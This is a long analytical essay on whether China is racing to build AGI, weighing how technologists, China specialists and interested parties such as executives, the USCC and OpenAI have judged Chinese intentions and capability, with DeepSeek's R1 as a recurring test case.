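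Liu's post also weakens Schneider's theory a little, because Chinese engineers evidently draw on science fiction too. Liu imagines the future as either communism or *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game about a city ruled by corporations, and expects to end up as a "mecha pilot" for AI agents. But he is describing competition between companies, and he wants frontier AI to be cheap and open to everyone because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI with it. His post is good evidence that competition can push a reluctant researcher along, though it doesn't show that the Chinese government feels the same pressure.

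Technologists also say that Chinese researchers read the same papers as everyone else. Methods do spread quickly, which supports this claim. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason step by step, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, which Amodei says essentially replicated it, came out the following January. Ideas about where AI is heading probably spread nearly as fast, and Thompson notes that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own self-improvement. Belief in AGI is therefore not confined to California. It is unclear how much of that belief reaches the Politburo, whose members don't read machine-learning papers but do get briefings from scientists such as Zheng Nanning.

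The strongest reply is that beliefs can change within months, as Amodei's did. In the September essay he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time, but that "over the last few months" he had become convinced of the need to slow down. If someone who had worked on AI for twelve years could change his mind that quickly, so could Xi. *Qiushi* insisted in July 2026 that AI was only a tool, then warned about human survival in November.

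This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base a long slowdown on the claim that China isn't racing. It does much less to support the claim that China is racing now. Xi would still have to adopt a new belief, which could happen next year, and even then he might seek an agreement or tighter control over his own labs.

### What technologists see that others may miss

Technologists have been right about the pace of progress when many others were not. In 2023 O'Shaughnessy, who has a technical background, thought that AI developers might soon run short of data and find ever-rising costs hard to sustain. Amodei and others who had measured how performance rose with computing power expected the trend to hold, and it did. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had proved "beyond doubt" that AI models were now strategically important, because of what it could do to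 computer security. By September he reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer.

The pace of AI progress affects how long any judgment about China stays valid. A 2024 assessment of Beijing's intentions describes how officials felt about chatbots that made frequent mistakes. Officials have since had to form a view of systems that can break into computer networks, and a specialist who hasn't followed the technology might not notice that they are now responding to different capabilities.

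Technologists can also tell which technical choices are significant. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% after R1 came out, and many people took the model for a sudden Chinese leap. Amodei thought DeepSeek's real innovation was V3, the base model it had released a month earlier to much less attention. Even V3's low cost was roughly what he expected, since the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year. He runs a competitor and had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but his explanation doesn't support the idea of a secret national sprint, because a talented company following the industry's usual cost trend would have produced the same model.

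He also corrected the opposite mistake. DeepSeek's figure of $6 million for training V3 made the company look like a cheap side project because it covered only one training run and left out the research behind it. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion, which would put its total spending close to that of the American labs. The $1 billion is much better evidence of Liang's ambitions than the $6 million.

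Outsiders can also misread a decision to work on efficiency, which Brookings treats as a separate race. Amodei explains that when labs find a cheaper way to train a model, they usually spend the savings on a smarter model, because it is worth so much more. A Chinese lab's work on efficiency may therefore be part of an attempt to reach AGI.

Technical knowledge doesn't make forecasts about China reliable, however, even when they concern hardware. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected power and industrial mobilisation, more than chips, to limit the largest computing clusters, and thought China could well outbuild America. Two years later China had plenty of power and too few chips. He also expected certain signs to get the Party's attention and lead it to make an extraordinary effort. Some of those signs have appeared, including AI that writes much of the leading companies' code, and the Party has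 taken notice in a clause of the Five-Year Plan and an article in *Qiushi*, but it hasn't made that effort.

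## What China specialists tend to miss

China specialists have also made a failed forecast about what China could build. In June 2023 three of them argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese AI was much weaker than people in Washington feared. Nineteen months later DeepSeek released R1. This mistake about capability doesn't discredit what specialists say about China's intentions, but some of the habits behind it also affect those judgments.

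### The 2023 forecast and DeepSeek

Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate that regulation might slow American companies enough for China to get ahead. Helen Toner of CSET, Jenny Xiao and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding soon replied in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) that China wasn't about to surge ahead, so Congress was free to regulate.

Their main estimate came from Chinese AI researchers, who told them that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. They also noted that *Forbes* had praised WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model from 2021, for having ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but that the count was inflated because WuDao combined several models. They found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia chips and only three that used Chinese ones. They expected censorship to hold developers back because nobody had a precise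 way to keep a model off a forbidden topic. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the models couldn't even count to ten, since eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

They allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner", but their summary was that China was behind by "years, not months". Many people in the industry agreed. The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) describes a lead of two to three years as the common assumption until DeepSeek upset it.

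R1 came out on January 20, 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the model it roughly matched. In September 2025, Toner told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the old estimate was "clearly not right anymore" and that R1 had surprised her. She now put the gap at six to 12 months. She also remembered the estimate as coming from Chinese investors and others in China, whereas the article credited researchers. Investors and researchers would have known different things, so it is hard to judge the original evidence.

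The gap may have been two years in June 2023 and then closed quickly, so R1 doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong at the time. But R1 did refute the expectation that China would stay years behind, along with one of the reasons for it. DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss Tiananmen, as Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* notes, yet it reasons very well about other things. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, had made a similar mistake. According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, he predicted that censorship would probably keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT's level. Both predictions were based on sound knowledge of Chinese politics but overestimated how much a ban on some subjects would damage a model's general ability.

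Toner, Xiao and Ding also gave a lot of weight to draft rules from April 2023 that would have covered research and development as well as products. The measures that took effect in August exempted systems that companies don't offer to the public. The drafters loosened the rules within four months, so specialists should be careful about treating a draft as a forecast.

Their point about chips has held up better. *Chinese AI Leaders Now Admit They Can't Surpass US Without Better Chips* (Huang and Qu, January 2026) reported that Justin Lin of Alibaba put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. DeepSeek's next major model, V4, still trailed its American competitors on benchmarks when it was released in April, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

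The article's picture of China as a follower has also survived. It compared Chinese labs to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. A month after R1, in Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), Toner compared them to hikers following someone through a snowy forest, where the first person has to find the path and tread down the snow. A hiker walking in those footprints can't shoot past a hesitating leader as easily as people expect when they picture two cars on a racetrack.

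Toner still stands by the article's conclusion that fear of China is no reason to leave AI unregulated, but that conclusion is weaker than it was. A country that leads by two or three years can adopt a regulation that slows it by six months and still be ahead. If it leads by only six months, the same regulation could erase its lead, even if the follower never overtakes it.

The article is about capability and regulation, not AGI as a goal, so R1 couldn't refute the applications-first reading, though people have used it that way. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a forum post, collects failed predictions, mostly by people worried about AI risk rather than by China specialists. One was that China had neither the resources to compete to build AGI nor any interest in doing so. DeepSeek's success mainly tested the claim about resources. A commenter asked for evidence that China was trying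 to build AGI, and not just useful AI that kept up with the West. The post's author replied that Chinese models were as good as OpenAI's and were open source, which only restated that China had caught up.

### Official texts run late

Policy documents take months to write, and the technology changes in the meantime. A specialist who depends on them can therefore accurately describe what Beijing thought about AI systems that are now out of date.

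In ChinaTalk's debate, the Believer cites the Politburo's 2023 statement on general AI. The Skeptic answers with a People's Daily article from a couple of months later, which explained general AI as systems that can do several tasks and said it was still in its "early stages". The Believer then cites a February 2025 article in the same newspaper by Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote that the world was passing from weak AI to strong, or human-level, AI. The Skeptic doesn't address this and turns to the industry ministry's 2023 plan for clusters of 1,024 chips. The Skeptic's two main documents on what "general AI" meant were therefore both written within about a year of ChatGPT's release, but the Skeptic used them to describe officials' views in 2025.

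Gao was one scientist, and his article didn't commit the government to anything. But the Skeptic needed to say that.

Official language also serves domestic purposes. Zilan Qian writes in ChinaTalk that state-backed labs have been "creatively interpreting" the AI+ programme to justify research aimed at AGI. A lab director who wants funding has good reason to describe a project in the current programme's terms, so an analyst who relies on that description may count AGI research as "application".

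Specialists can reply that they study who attends meetings as well as reading texts. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) recalls an analysis of the experts invited to the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI. The analysis found that these experts resembled Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the field who warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, more than Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are overblown. This clue to what Xi might be hearing came a year and a half before *Qiushi* warned about human survival, and it wasn't in the session's readout.

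China specialists can also argue that official plans are the right evidence for a state that changes slowly, even though the plans are slow to change too. Ministries and provinces act on plans, so a change of mind that never reaches a plan may not affect much spending. This is a good argument if the question is what the Chinese state is doing now. It is less useful to anyone who needs early warning, because the plan would come after the decision.

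### When the application is a general agent

In the applications-first reading, spreading AI and building AGI are different activities that compete for money and attention. The two activities looked very different in early 2025. The Skeptic joked that AI+ meant "AI + literally anything but AGI", and looked forward to AI rice cookers and karaoke machines.

By that August the State Council had set national adoption targets that included AI agents. Agents that answer customers' complaints and agents that write software are both applications in the Skeptic's sense, but a lab can also use the second kind to build its next model. MiniMax already relies on AI for most of its new code, yet Qian notes that other Chinese companies regard it as a purely commercial firm with no ambition to reach AGI. Anyone sorting companies by their stated aims would have classed MiniMax as an applications company and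 stopped tracking it.

How serious this is depends on how AI develops, which is a question about the technology rather than China. Toner told Clearer Thinking that AI might soon become as smart as people and then build still better AI, though in early 2025 she didn't think this very likely. If that doesn't happen, she said, how countries apply AI matters a great deal. A specialist who says that Beijing has chosen applications over AGI is therefore assuming something about the technology, often without saying so. If general agents keep improving, a government could choose applications and get something close to AGI as well.

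The specialists' best reply is that purpose still matters. Qian cites Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, and Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei. Both say that China's priority is to use AI on practical problems. A government with that priority will buy agents that are cheap and good enough, and won't sacrifice other aims to have the best ones first. I doubt many technologists would dispute this as an account of motives. But Americans who ask whether it is safe to pause need to know whether China will end up with AGI, intentionally or not.

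In his 2023 Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding judged countries by "diffusion", meaning how well they spread a technology through the economy, and found China far from being a technological superpower. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he points to its limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. Ben Murphy observed about the Five-Year Plan that heavy emphasis can be a sign that earlier policy has failed. Beijing may talk about applying AI so much partly because Chinese firms have been slow to do it. If so, the volume of talk overstates how far Beijing prefers applications to AGI.

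### Who gets to speak

Much of what specialists know comes from conversations, and the people who talk to foreigners aren't a random sample. *Mandate of AI*, an essay on afraw's blog, describes asking Chinese AI researchers in person what future they wanted. They all gave the same modest answer, that they wanted AI to replace them. Founders of robotics companies said they wanted to solve the labour shortage. The essay calls this "the wisdom of what not to say" in front of Westerners who might write it down.

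Conferences have the same problem. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* reports that the panellists broadly agreed that China wasn't treating AI as a race centred on AGI. One of them came from the institute that Gong heads. He may well be right, but an official who thought China should race would be unlikely to say so publicly at Davos. Governments also choose who attends official talks. Toner's impression is that Washington sent some of its best AI policy people to the 2024 talks on AI in Geneva, while Beijing sent diplomats who specialised in America and knew almost nothing about AI. If the Chinese side showed little interest in AGI there, that could reflect the choice of delegates rather than the government's views.

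The same caution applies to "Track II" dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between scholars, former officials and others. A reader who had attended some of them commented under ChinaTalk's debate that they had met more sceptics of a Chinese AGI race than believers, but sensibly added that this was "hardly dispositive".

Specialists know about this problem, and the evidence from conversations isn't all scripted. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Toner describes a discussion at which the Chinese organisers disagreed among themselves about whether to concentrate on superintelligence or include broader questions of development, which people reciting an agreed line wouldn't have done. The joke about counting to ten also suggests that people speak more freely in private. The bias can also run the other way, as it does with founders who are raising money. Still, outsiders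 learned in detail how Liang Wenfeng expects to reach AGI only through a leak, and no Politburo member's private views have leaked.

### Present aims and future ones

A specialist can be right about what Beijing wants today and still mislead people who are planning for 2030. Kyle Chan, who thinks Beijing isn't racing to AGI, gives a good example of how much its aims can change in *How China became climate-pilled* (2026). China makes and uses most of the world's clean technology, and Chan argues that energy security isn't the only reason. If it were, the government wouldn't be trying so hard to give up coal, which China has in abundance. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers sincerely believe climate change is dangerous but didn't always, and he dates the turning point to the late 2000s. Someone who had correctly described their views in 2000 would have been a poor guide to the 2010s.

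Chan uses the comparison to argue that Beijing could come to take AI safety seriously if it saw safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. A change of mind could therefore lead to more caution as easily as to a race. In one of the imagined scenarios in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a powerful Chinese model alarms the Party, which extends its licensing to cover hacking ability as well as political content. Such scenarios let readers consider how Beijing would respond to something it hasn't yet seen, which a description of present policy can't do.

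Specialists usually reply that they never claimed to be forecasting, and often that's true. But the people who rely on them tend to forget that their assessments describe China at a particular time. Qian describes a "thank god" instinct among observers of the competition, who thought Beijing's lack of interest in AGI gave America more time to extend its lead or safety research more time to catch up. In December 2025, the AI policy writer Dean Ball was glad that China didn't seem "AGI-pilled", but worried that if it changed its mind late, it would have to pay more to catch up.

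### "Not AGI-pilled", from 2025 to 2026

"AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is near and will be decisive. ChinaTalk's April 2025 debate, written by an anonymous contributor, used a stricter definition, the belief that AI is likely to surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive fields within years rather than decades, which would justify huge investment in it.

By that standard, the Skeptic won on government policy. ChinaTalk found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. Even the "megaproject" that followed the 2017 AI plan had spent only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. Xi liked to invoke the national mobilisation that had given China nuclear weapons and a satellite, but he hadn't applied it to AGI. ChinaTalk reached a different verdict on companies, accepting that founders such as Liang dreamed of AGI. It called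 the whole debate a snapshot that might become outdated, and said it would reconsider if the government or major investors began "radically centralizing resources" and changed their tone in public.

Toner sided with the Skeptic that September. She thought it very clear that China was pushing for both applications and AGI, but she doubted its conviction. She also said the US government didn't seem very "AGI-pilled" either, which makes it harder to treat the phrase as describing a difference between the two countries.

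The claim still had confident defenders in early 2026. Chan wrote in February that Beijing seemed not to care about the race, and Costigan (2026) wrote in March that Beijing was "not on board with the race to AGI, however defined". That month's Five-Year Plan led Qian to say that the claim was becoming harder to sustain. By September, Thompson thought the experts were becoming less certain.

One of ChinaTalk's two signs, the change of tone, has partly appeared, in the plan and in *Qiushi*. The other, centralisation, hasn't, and the leading labs remain rivals. The claim that "China isn't AGI-pilled" has therefore held up fairly well for the government, but it is now wrong for the best-known labs. People who make it without specifying whom they mean are combining a reasonable judgment with an outdated one.

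### Whether knowing more about AI would have helped

Specialists have revised their views of capability more openly than their views of intention. Toner withdrew the two-to-three-year estimate on a podcast. The think tank CSIS concluded in March 2025 that it was unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two (Lim, 2025, *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*). On intention, Hannas and Chang have changed their account of what the Chinese term for general AI means, and Qian thinks a translation that was safe in 2017 no longer is. Ding hasn't needed to revise his main thesis. In an early 2026 interview reposted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), he still expected diffusion to decide the competition over decades. The difference is partly due to the evidence, since R1's release date and test scores made it obvious that the old estimate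 had failed, while specialists have nothing comparable to show them when the Politburo has changed its mind.

Toner's career helps test whether more technical knowledge would have helped. She has an engineering degree, spent nine months in Beijing in 2018 studying Mandarin and Chinese AI, and sat on OpenAI's board, where she saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. Few China specialists could have known more about frontier AI than she did when she co-wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article, but R1 still surprised her. She later cited a technical explanation from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that reasoning models were new and needed little computing power at first, so o1 was the easiest one DeepSeek would ever have to copy. That is a good reason to expect the gap to widen again, but Brundage gave it after R1 was released.

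Technical knowledge does not reliably lead people to see a race. Toner says she has her "feet in two worlds", the AI safety community and a research centre where most of her colleagues aren't strong believers in AGI. She doubts that Beijing is pushing hard for AGI the way the leading American labs are. Hannas and Chang, who work at the same centre and are China specialists first, emphasise China's pursuit of AGI more.

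Technical knowledge seems to change what specialists notice. Qian could recognise self-improvement in the Shanghai Innovation Institute's research because she knew what American labs were trying to automate. Technical knowledge may also change which questions specialists think they can study. CSET had published little on AGI, and Toner explained in 2025 that there had been a "giant gulf" between the systems researchers could test and the ones people worried about. Over two years that gulf had narrowed enough for the centre's evidence-based methods to be useful, and CSET was hiring someone to work on frontier AI.

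## Whose expertise shaped the race narrative

Many of the people who told Washington that America was in an AI race with China were company executives, defence contractors and congressional advisers, not China specialists or AI researchers. Their definition of the race changed much more than the Chinese evidence they cited. In 2017 most of them meant a race for leadership in AI generally, and AGI became a common goal only after ChatGPT appeared.

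### From the 2017 plan to the chip controls

American alarm began with the New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017. Transformer describes an early reaction, a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote of a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. The article's evidence from China was the State Council's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That was fair evidence for a warning about AI leadership in general, but not about AGI, since the plan mentions general AI once, in a box of research topics.

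According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. No such project has come to light, and one official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch.

Kai-Fu Lee, who knew both the technology and China, wrote the best-known book on the subject, *AI Superpowers* (2018). A computer scientist, he had run Google's Chinese operation before becoming a venture capitalist in Beijing. He cited China's data, tenacious entrepreneurs and government support as advantages. He thought AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, and that AGI was probably at least decades away. He expected China to do well because the contest no longer depended on breakthroughs, so readers who took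 the book as a warning about Chinese AGI misread it. Lee also invested in Chinese AI companies, which gave him a reason to be optimistic about them.

American executives cited the race in arguments about regulation and contracts. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI. His company, Scale AI, won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022.

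The National Security Commission on AI gave the race narrative official standing in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The commissioners wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." They asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. China's plans, resources and progress are reasonable evidence that it wanted to lead in AI, but they don't show what kind of AI it wanted.

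In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials publicly cited China's military modernisation, weapons programmes and surveillance. Kristy Loke and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh write in The Wire China that the administration was also "reportedly" motivated by a desire to lead in AGI. A WIRED investigation, summarised by Transformer, traced the key work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cybersecurity, and Tarun Chhabra, a national security strategist.

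AGI's part in those first controls is hard to establish. According to Transformer, senior officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release, but the controls came out a month before that. AGI may have mattered to the few people who designed them, and it is a more plausible motive for the rules that followed. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a March 2025 New York Times interview with Buchanan, headlined "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", but a headline from 2025 isn't evidence of why officials acted in 2022.

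Chhabra is now head of national security policy at Anthropic. In a 2026 interview, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, he cited a Politburo session on AI, Xi's view of AI as a strategic technology, and China's record of subsidising industries to capture markets. China specialists use the same kind of evidence, but Chhabra used it to argue that Beijing would subsidise its AI companies to drive out competitors, which it could do without any interest in AGI.

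### The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made the most explicit official call for a race to AGI. It proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" and multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in its system for allocating industrial goods.

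The recommendation appears at the start of USCC's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The chapter contains plenty of evidence about Chinese AI, but none of it supports the claim that China intends to build AGI.

| What the commission cites | What it supports |
|---|---|
| the 2017 plan's goal of leading in AI by 2030 | ambition in AI generally |
| the premier's announcement of AI+ in March 2024 | use of AI in industry |
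| more than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014 | independence from foreign suppliers |
| about 50 companies developing AI models | a crowded market |
| 119 AI-related contracts among almost 2,000 that the Chinese military awarded in part of 2020 | military uses such as drones and surveillance |

Much of the chapter describes Chinese weakness. The commissioners report that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, that Alibaba's chairman put Chinese AI at least two years behind, and that China struggled to adopt AI at scale. They do mention Project 596, China's own Manhattan Project, which produced an atomic bomb in 1964, but that does not show China was running another in 2024.

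The commission consulted China specialists who could have judged whether Beijing wanted AGI, but it cites none of them on that question. The chapter draws on a hearing held that February, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), which Jacob Helberg co-chaired. Ngor Luong's testimony, CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, covered Chinese investment, institutions and AI governance. The commissioners also cite Matt Sheehan on data, Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer on computing power, and, in a footnote, the *Foreign Affairs* article in which Toner, Xiao and Ding played down Chinese AI.

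Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." A freelance journalist checked this claim against the commission's full 793-page report in *The Obsolete Newsletter* and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in recommendations that America build it. The journalist also found mistakes that an AI researcher would probably have caught. The commissioners refer to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and call OpenAI a model. They define AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people, then add that it would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which is a much higher standard.

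A reader called Seth replied that the technical errors were irrelevant, because someone can get the details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. Seth also objected that the 2017 plan, which the journalist had relied on, reveals little about Beijing's private position seven years later. The journalist answered that the commission's failure to find evidence was "pretty convincing evidence in itself".

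Michael Kuiken, the former Senate aide who proposed the recommendation, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that he had told his colleagues "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and that they shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. He added that AGI seemed to be where everyone was headed. On this account, the recommendation was a precaution that didn't depend on any finding about Chinese intentions. Preparing for an unpleasant surprise can be reasonable, but Helberg described the possibility as something China was already doing.

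There appears to be no published count of witnesses or citations by expertise, so it is unclear how often Congress hears from each kind of expert. USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) counts 50 expert witnesses at six hearings and lists the kinds of employers they came from, including government, companies, universities and think tanks. Those categories don't show expertise, since a think-tank witness could be a Chinese linguist or a chip engineer. A researcher could do the count from the hearing transcripts, which the commission posts online.

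### OpenAI's submission and the AI Action Plan

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its proposals for a national AI plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that OpenAI invoked the rivalry in every proposal, including requests for faster data-centre construction and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The date probably comes from the 2017 plan, which set a goal for 2030 and had alarmed Booz Allen and CSIS.

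Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doesn't dispute that there is a race, but argues that scrapping safety rules would still make America less secure, because advances in AI spread to rivals within months while the country that dropped its safeguards remains exposed. Evidence that China was racing to AGI therefore wouldn't be enough to justify what OpenAI and other companies were asking for.

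The administration published its AI Action Plan that July with "Winning the Race" on the cover, but it no longer meant a race to AGI. David Sacks defined winning as getting the world to use American technology. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, quoted in Transformer, dismissed imminent AGI as a harmful idea that events had all but disproved. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that national security experts were unhappy with the same administration for letting Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to China. Those sales make more sense under Sacks's definition than in a race to AGI.

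### Who gains from the claim

In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American companies, investors and their allies in government did most to build the race narrative, and that they benefit from it. In April 2026 he and three co-authors followed it with a study of technology companies as power brokers, and one of them based the Transformer article on that study.

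They also give many examples besides OpenAI. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a proposed law on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

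Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it a fiction that China is already racing for a permanent AI advantage, but he doesn't dismiss AGI itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely.

He and Loke write in their article that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent, and that there was no sign of a large, Manhattan-style investment in China. They also point to the Party's 2024 resolution on reform, which led to a law promoting private business in April 2025. A state preparing to take charge of AGI development would be unlikely to loosen its control over companies. They conclude that there is a race to AGI, but that "it is being run between U.S. companies".

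The missing investment is the best of this evidence. A law on private business is a very indirect clue to what leaders think about AGI, and Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh don't name the advisers. They also wrote before the Five-Year Plan mentioned general AI and before Chinese labs began to talk openly about self-improvement.

A claim can be true even if most people who make it gain from it. OpenAI would want data centres whether or not China was racing, so its lobbying is poor evidence of whether China is. Scepticism can also be profitable. Nvidia, which has called export controls "misguided", would sell more chips if officials stopped believing in a race to AGI. Funding doesn't neatly separate the two camps either. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET and RAND, two of the institutions that Transformer thinks shaped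 Biden's policy.

Profit also doesn't explain everyone who believes in the race, or in something close to it. Matheny came to the subject through research on threats to human survival. Hannas and Chang base their case on Chinese research papers, and Matthew Johnson bases his on policy documents. As far as is known, none of these three China specialists has an AI product to sell. Their claim is weaker than Helberg's, because a government can pursue AGI without racing for it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is most useful for explaining how the stronger claim spread so widely with so little Chinese evidence behind it.

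### Schmidt, Graylin and the officials

Schmidt has since changed his position. In March 2025 he, Wang and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, largely because rivals might sabotage it. They still thought superintelligence could be decisive, and compared a country that alone possessed it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, in a line that Amadori and colleagues quote.

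By August Schmidt was less sure that AGI was the right goal. He and Selina Xu, who works on China and technology policy in his office, wrote in the New York Times that nobody knew how soon AGI would arrive. They thought Silicon Valley's fixation on it could leave America behind China in using existing AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, published a similar argument. CSET thought Schmidt and Shanahan overlooked China's pursuit of AGI, but agreed that concentrating on large language models was distracting American companies from practical uses and other approaches. Schmidt still wanted to compete with China, but had changed his mind about the aim of the competition.

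Alvin Graylin rejects the idea of an AI race altogether. He has worked in technology for about 35 years and is now at the Asia Society and Stanford. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he says America spends over a trillion dollars a year on AI while China spends $50–80 billion and scores within 2–3% of it on benchmarks. He also denies that DeepSeek was a national project. In his account, its founder had chips to spare from his quantitative trading business because Xi had restricted it. The founder then hired graduates who would have struggled to get into America, and developed cheaper methods because he couldn't buy the best chips.

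These details are good evidence against a race directed from Beijing. Graylin's example of a food delivery company helps his argument less. He says the company trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 50,000 Huawei chips, apparently after the founder's side project grew. This also suggests Beijing wasn't directing the work, but training a near-frontier model at a delivery company sounds a lot like the American spending he criticises.

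Graylin is less reliable on Chinese policy. He says AI+ aims to reach 70% of industry within four or five years and 90% within nine or ten. The actual targets are for smart devices and agents, by 2027 and 2030. To show that America could safely regulate AI, he points out that Chinese regulators have checked 700 or 800 models before release. That is a fair answer to people who think China has no rules, but checks on public products don't show that China would slow its frontier research if America did.

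American officials had not settled on one view by late 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's declaration, reported that September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Earlier in the year, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Yet after meeting Xi in November, Trump talked about joint guardrails, and Bessent praised the two leaders' agreement on military AI. Neither man's statements depend on Beijing racing to AGI, because both men want America to lead and presumably would whatever China was doing.

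### How the claim could become true

In what international relations scholars call a "security dilemma," one country's precautions frighten another into taking its own, which then seem to confirm the first country's fears. If Congress funded the Manhattan Project that the commission proposed, Chinese leaders who had thought of AI as something like electricity would see the American state spending enormous sums on a machine meant to surpass the sharpest human minds. They might decide that the Americans knew something they didn't, or that it was too dangerous to assume otherwise. They could then pool the country's chips, put the leading labs under state direction and make their research secret. That would give American officials sound evidence, missing in 2024, that China was racing to build such a machine.

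Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale with chips. The USCC itself writes that American controls have spurred China's chip industry to develop faster and spend more. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, also warns that American policy could trigger a conflict and wreck efforts to agree on AI safety. But the chip investment the USCC describes goes back to 2014, eight years before the controls. American pressure therefore seems to have accelerated an existing policy, which is easier than giving Beijing a new goal.

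The narrative may also make it harder to argue for caution inside China. Samm Sacks, a China technology specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained about the plan's first line, which declares a race for "global dominance" in AI. The participant said it made life very hard for people in China trying to advocate safety guardrails. This is one person's complaint, but an official in Beijing who wanted stricter limits on frontier research would face the same objection that Amodei faces in Washington.

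So far the prophecy has not been self-fulfilling. Two years after the commission's recommendation, Beijing had not merged its leading labs or publicly centralised their chips. American talk of a race may not be enough to start one, or Chinese officials may have noticed that Congress had not set up the project either.

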